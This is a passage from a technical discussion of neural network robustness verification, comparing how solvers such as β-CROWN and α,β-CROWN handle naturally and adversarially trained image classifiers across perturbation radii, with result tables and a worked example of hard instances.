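The "Mix" networks give a first hint about natural training, because half of their loss is the natural loss. Compared with purely adversarial training, including the natural loss roughly doubled the share of images that β-CROWN left undecided, from 6.0% to 11.5% for CNN-A and from 3.5% to 7.0% for the version trained at the larger radius. Dathathri and colleagues noticed the same pattern with every verification method they tried. However, the Mix networks classified more unperturbed images correctly.

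These numbers are small, 12 against 23 images and 7 against 14, with only one network of each kind, and the trend may not extend to purely natural training. Still, it is evidence against the idea that natural training makes instances easy.

The digit classifier with 93 undecided images is the only one that Dathathri and colleagues label as naturally trained. It has just two hidden layers of 100 neurons, and they took it from Salman and colleagues together with an adversarially trained network of the same architecture. The results, in percent of test images, are:

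| Training | ε | Classified correctly | Survived the attack | Linear programming | Mixed-integer solver | Semidefinite solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 0.05 | 98.0 | 46.6 | 1.8 | 6.0 | 28.0 |
| Adversarial | 0.1 | 96.8 | 84.0 | 33.2 | 34.4 | 79.2 |

The semidefinite solver verified 60% of the surviving images for the naturally trained network and 94% for the other, even though the second test used twice the radius. Linear programming showed a wider gap, verifying 4% and 40%, though loose initial bounds may again have lowered these figures. Because each training method is represented by only one network, chance in training could explain part of the difference. Still, the naturally trained network has only 200 hidden neurons, and a strong solver in 2020 left almost a fifth of all test images undecided.

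Today's solvers would probably do better on this network, but the improvement on the convolutional networks doesn't show how much better. *Beta-CROWN* tested seven of the networks from the 2020 paper, but not this one.

It did include five other digit classifiers from the test collection of ERAN, an older solver. The results table doesn't list how they were trained, but their makers used no defence against attacks, so they count as naturally trained. Four are fully connected, with five or eight layers of 100 or 200 neurons. On 1,000 images each, β-CROWN left between 12.7% and 20.0% of the images undecided, and at both widths it left more undecided for the deeper network.

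The results for the fifth, a small convolutional network, were very different. β-CROWN verified 72.7% of the images, close to the upper bound of 73.2%, in an average of seven seconds. Plain CROWN verified only 15.8%, so most of the proofs needed more than simple bounds. A modern search can therefore settle almost every image for a naturally trained network, at least when the network is this small and recognises digits.

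Dathathri and colleagues also verified the decoder of a variational autoencoder, which did well although they describe no adversarial or certified term in its training. A variational autoencoder compresses an image into a few numbers, and its decoder turns them back into a picture. The property to verify was that this picture stays close to the original when the numbers change slightly. On 100 digits, the share the solver verified was close to the share the attack failed to break, for changes of up to a tenth of each number's standard deviation. Interval bounds verified the same share only for changes about 50 times smaller.

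The decoder has about 10,000 neurons, 50 times as many as the naturally trained classifier, but its encoder outputs only 16 values, so at most 16 numbers can vary, compared with all 784 pixels in the classifier. This fits the earlier finding that effective input dimension predicts difficulty better than network size does, though the two properties being checked also differ in other ways.

### Easy below, easy above, hard in between

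Each correctly classified image has a critical radius, beyond which a counterexample exists. A verifier can quickly prove robustness well below this radius, where the margin is large and the bounds are tight, and an attack finds a counterexample well above it. The hard instances lie between the radius where simple bounds first fail and the radius where attacks start to succeed.

The two-neuron example from the first section can be extended to show this. Take 20 copies of the pair h2 − h1, each with its own input, and add one further input v that lowers the output directly:

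y = 0.6 − v + Σ (h2 − h1)

Every input ranges over [−ε, ε]. The pairs always cancel, so the true minimum is 0.6 − ε and the critical radius is 0.6. But each pair that the solver hasn't split lowers the linear bound by 0.5ε.

| ε | True minimum | First linear bound | Copies to split | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0 | Proof at once |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 11 | Proof with 2,048 leaves |
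| 0.2 | 0.4 | −1.6 | 17 | Proof with about 131,000 leaves |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | −3.8 | 20 | Proof with about a million leaves |
| 0.7 | −0.1 | −7.1 | – | Counterexample at once |

Increasing the perturbation radius makes verification harder because it shrinks the margin and loosens the bounds. The difficulty drops sharply once a counterexample is easy to find. In a real network the drop is less sudden, because just above the critical radius the counterexamples may occupy a tiny part of the region and an attack can miss them.

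Zhang and colleagues deliberately searched for radii that made verification hard. For each image, they started with a range from 0 to 16/255 and tested the midpoint with a basic branch-and-bound solver. They raised the radius if the solver found a proof without splitting, and lowered it if the solver found a counterexample without splitting. They kept the first radius at which the solver had to split. Of the resulting 690 problems, α,β-CROWN decided 307 (44%) within 1,000 seconds on an ordinary processor.

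*Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses 500 questions about what appear to be the same five networks. α,β-CROWN decided 371 of them (74%) with the same time limit and a similar machine. On the smallest of the three CIFAR-10 networks, it decided 34% of the questions in one paper and 83% in the other. In 2021, β-CROWN decided 97% of a third set of questions about that network, with an hour for each and a graphics processor. Different settings explain some of the spread, but the choice of questions, including their radii, probably explains much of it.

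The hard band also contains more false properties than a single solver finds. In the experiment by Ren and colleagues, α,β-CROWN found seven counterexamples and left 129 problems undecided, while Oliva, a solver by Zhang and colleagues that looks for counterexamples first, found 44. Unless one of the solvers made an error, at least 37 of the 129 undecided properties were false. Attack accuracy can also be too high, because an attack can miss counterexamples.

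Naturally trained networks have a lower range of radii where verification is hard, because most images have a counterexample close by. For the naturally trained classifier, more than half of the test digits had a counterexample within 0.05, while for its adversarially trained counterpart, 84% survived an attack at 0.1. A radius that gives quick proofs for one network can therefore be in the middle of the hard range for another.

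Naturally trained networks can be easy to verify at radii below the band, as Deshmukh and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results at a radius of 0.001 suggest. But that radius is only about a quarter of a grey level. Stored images use whole grey levels, so a region that small contains no other image that could be stored this way.

At radii above the band, naturally trained networks are easy in a less useful sense, because an attack finds a counterexample for nearly every image. If "easy" means that solvers decide a large share of instances, the claim that natural training produces easy instances can therefore be true at very small and very large radii. At radii in between, it depends on the network. The claim holds for the small convolutional network, but it was false at a radius of 0.05 for the digit classifier that the 2020 solvers tried, and β-CROWN still left many images undecided on ERAN's four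 fully connected networks.

### Whether better solvers are closing the gap

Solvers have clearly improved on small adversarially trained networks, but there is little sign of improvement on larger ones. De Palma tested the adversarially trained teachers from his distillation experiments, which have the seven-layer CNN-7 architecture. He ran a branch-and-bound solver with α,β-CROWN-style bounds for up to 600 seconds per image. The table compares one of these teachers with two of the earlier networks, all trained adversarially and tested on CIFAR-10 at 2/255.

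| Network | Survived the attack | Verified | Images tested by the solver | Verified as a share of survivors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-A-Adv | 50.0% | 44.0% | 200 | 88% |
| CNN-B-Adv | 65.0% | 46.5% | 200 | 72% |
| CNN-7 | 73.3% | 1.2% | 500 | about 2% |

From the top row to the bottom, the networks become more resistant to attacks, while the share of that resistance a solver can prove falls from 88% to almost nothing. The last row used the newest solver and a generous time limit, so old software or slow hardware can't explain the fall. In 2020, Dathathri and colleagues saw the gap between observed and provable resistance widen with network size, both in their main results and in preliminary experiments on larger networks.

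This agrees with the α,β-CROWN team's experience with adversarially trained residual networks, but it doesn't prove that size is the cause. The three networks also differ in depth and training details. The CNN-7 was trained with an ℓ1 penalty, which should, if anything, have made it easier to verify.

The radius matters here too. The solver verified no images for De Palma's teacher on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, although the teacher still classified 41.6% correctly under attack. On TinyImageNet at 1/255, it verified 17.4%, compared with an attack accuracy of 34.2% on the full test set. It verified none at 1/255 on ImageNet64, a version of ImageNet with photos shrunk to 64 × 64 pixels.

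None of the brackets above is for a naturally trained transformer or large convolutional classifier. The competition's proofs about VGG-16 don't provide one, because the VGG-16 properties differ so much in how many pixels may change. If a CNN-7 were trained naturally and tested at 2/255, it might well have a higher decided share than De Palma's teacher, because an attack would probably falsify most of its images.
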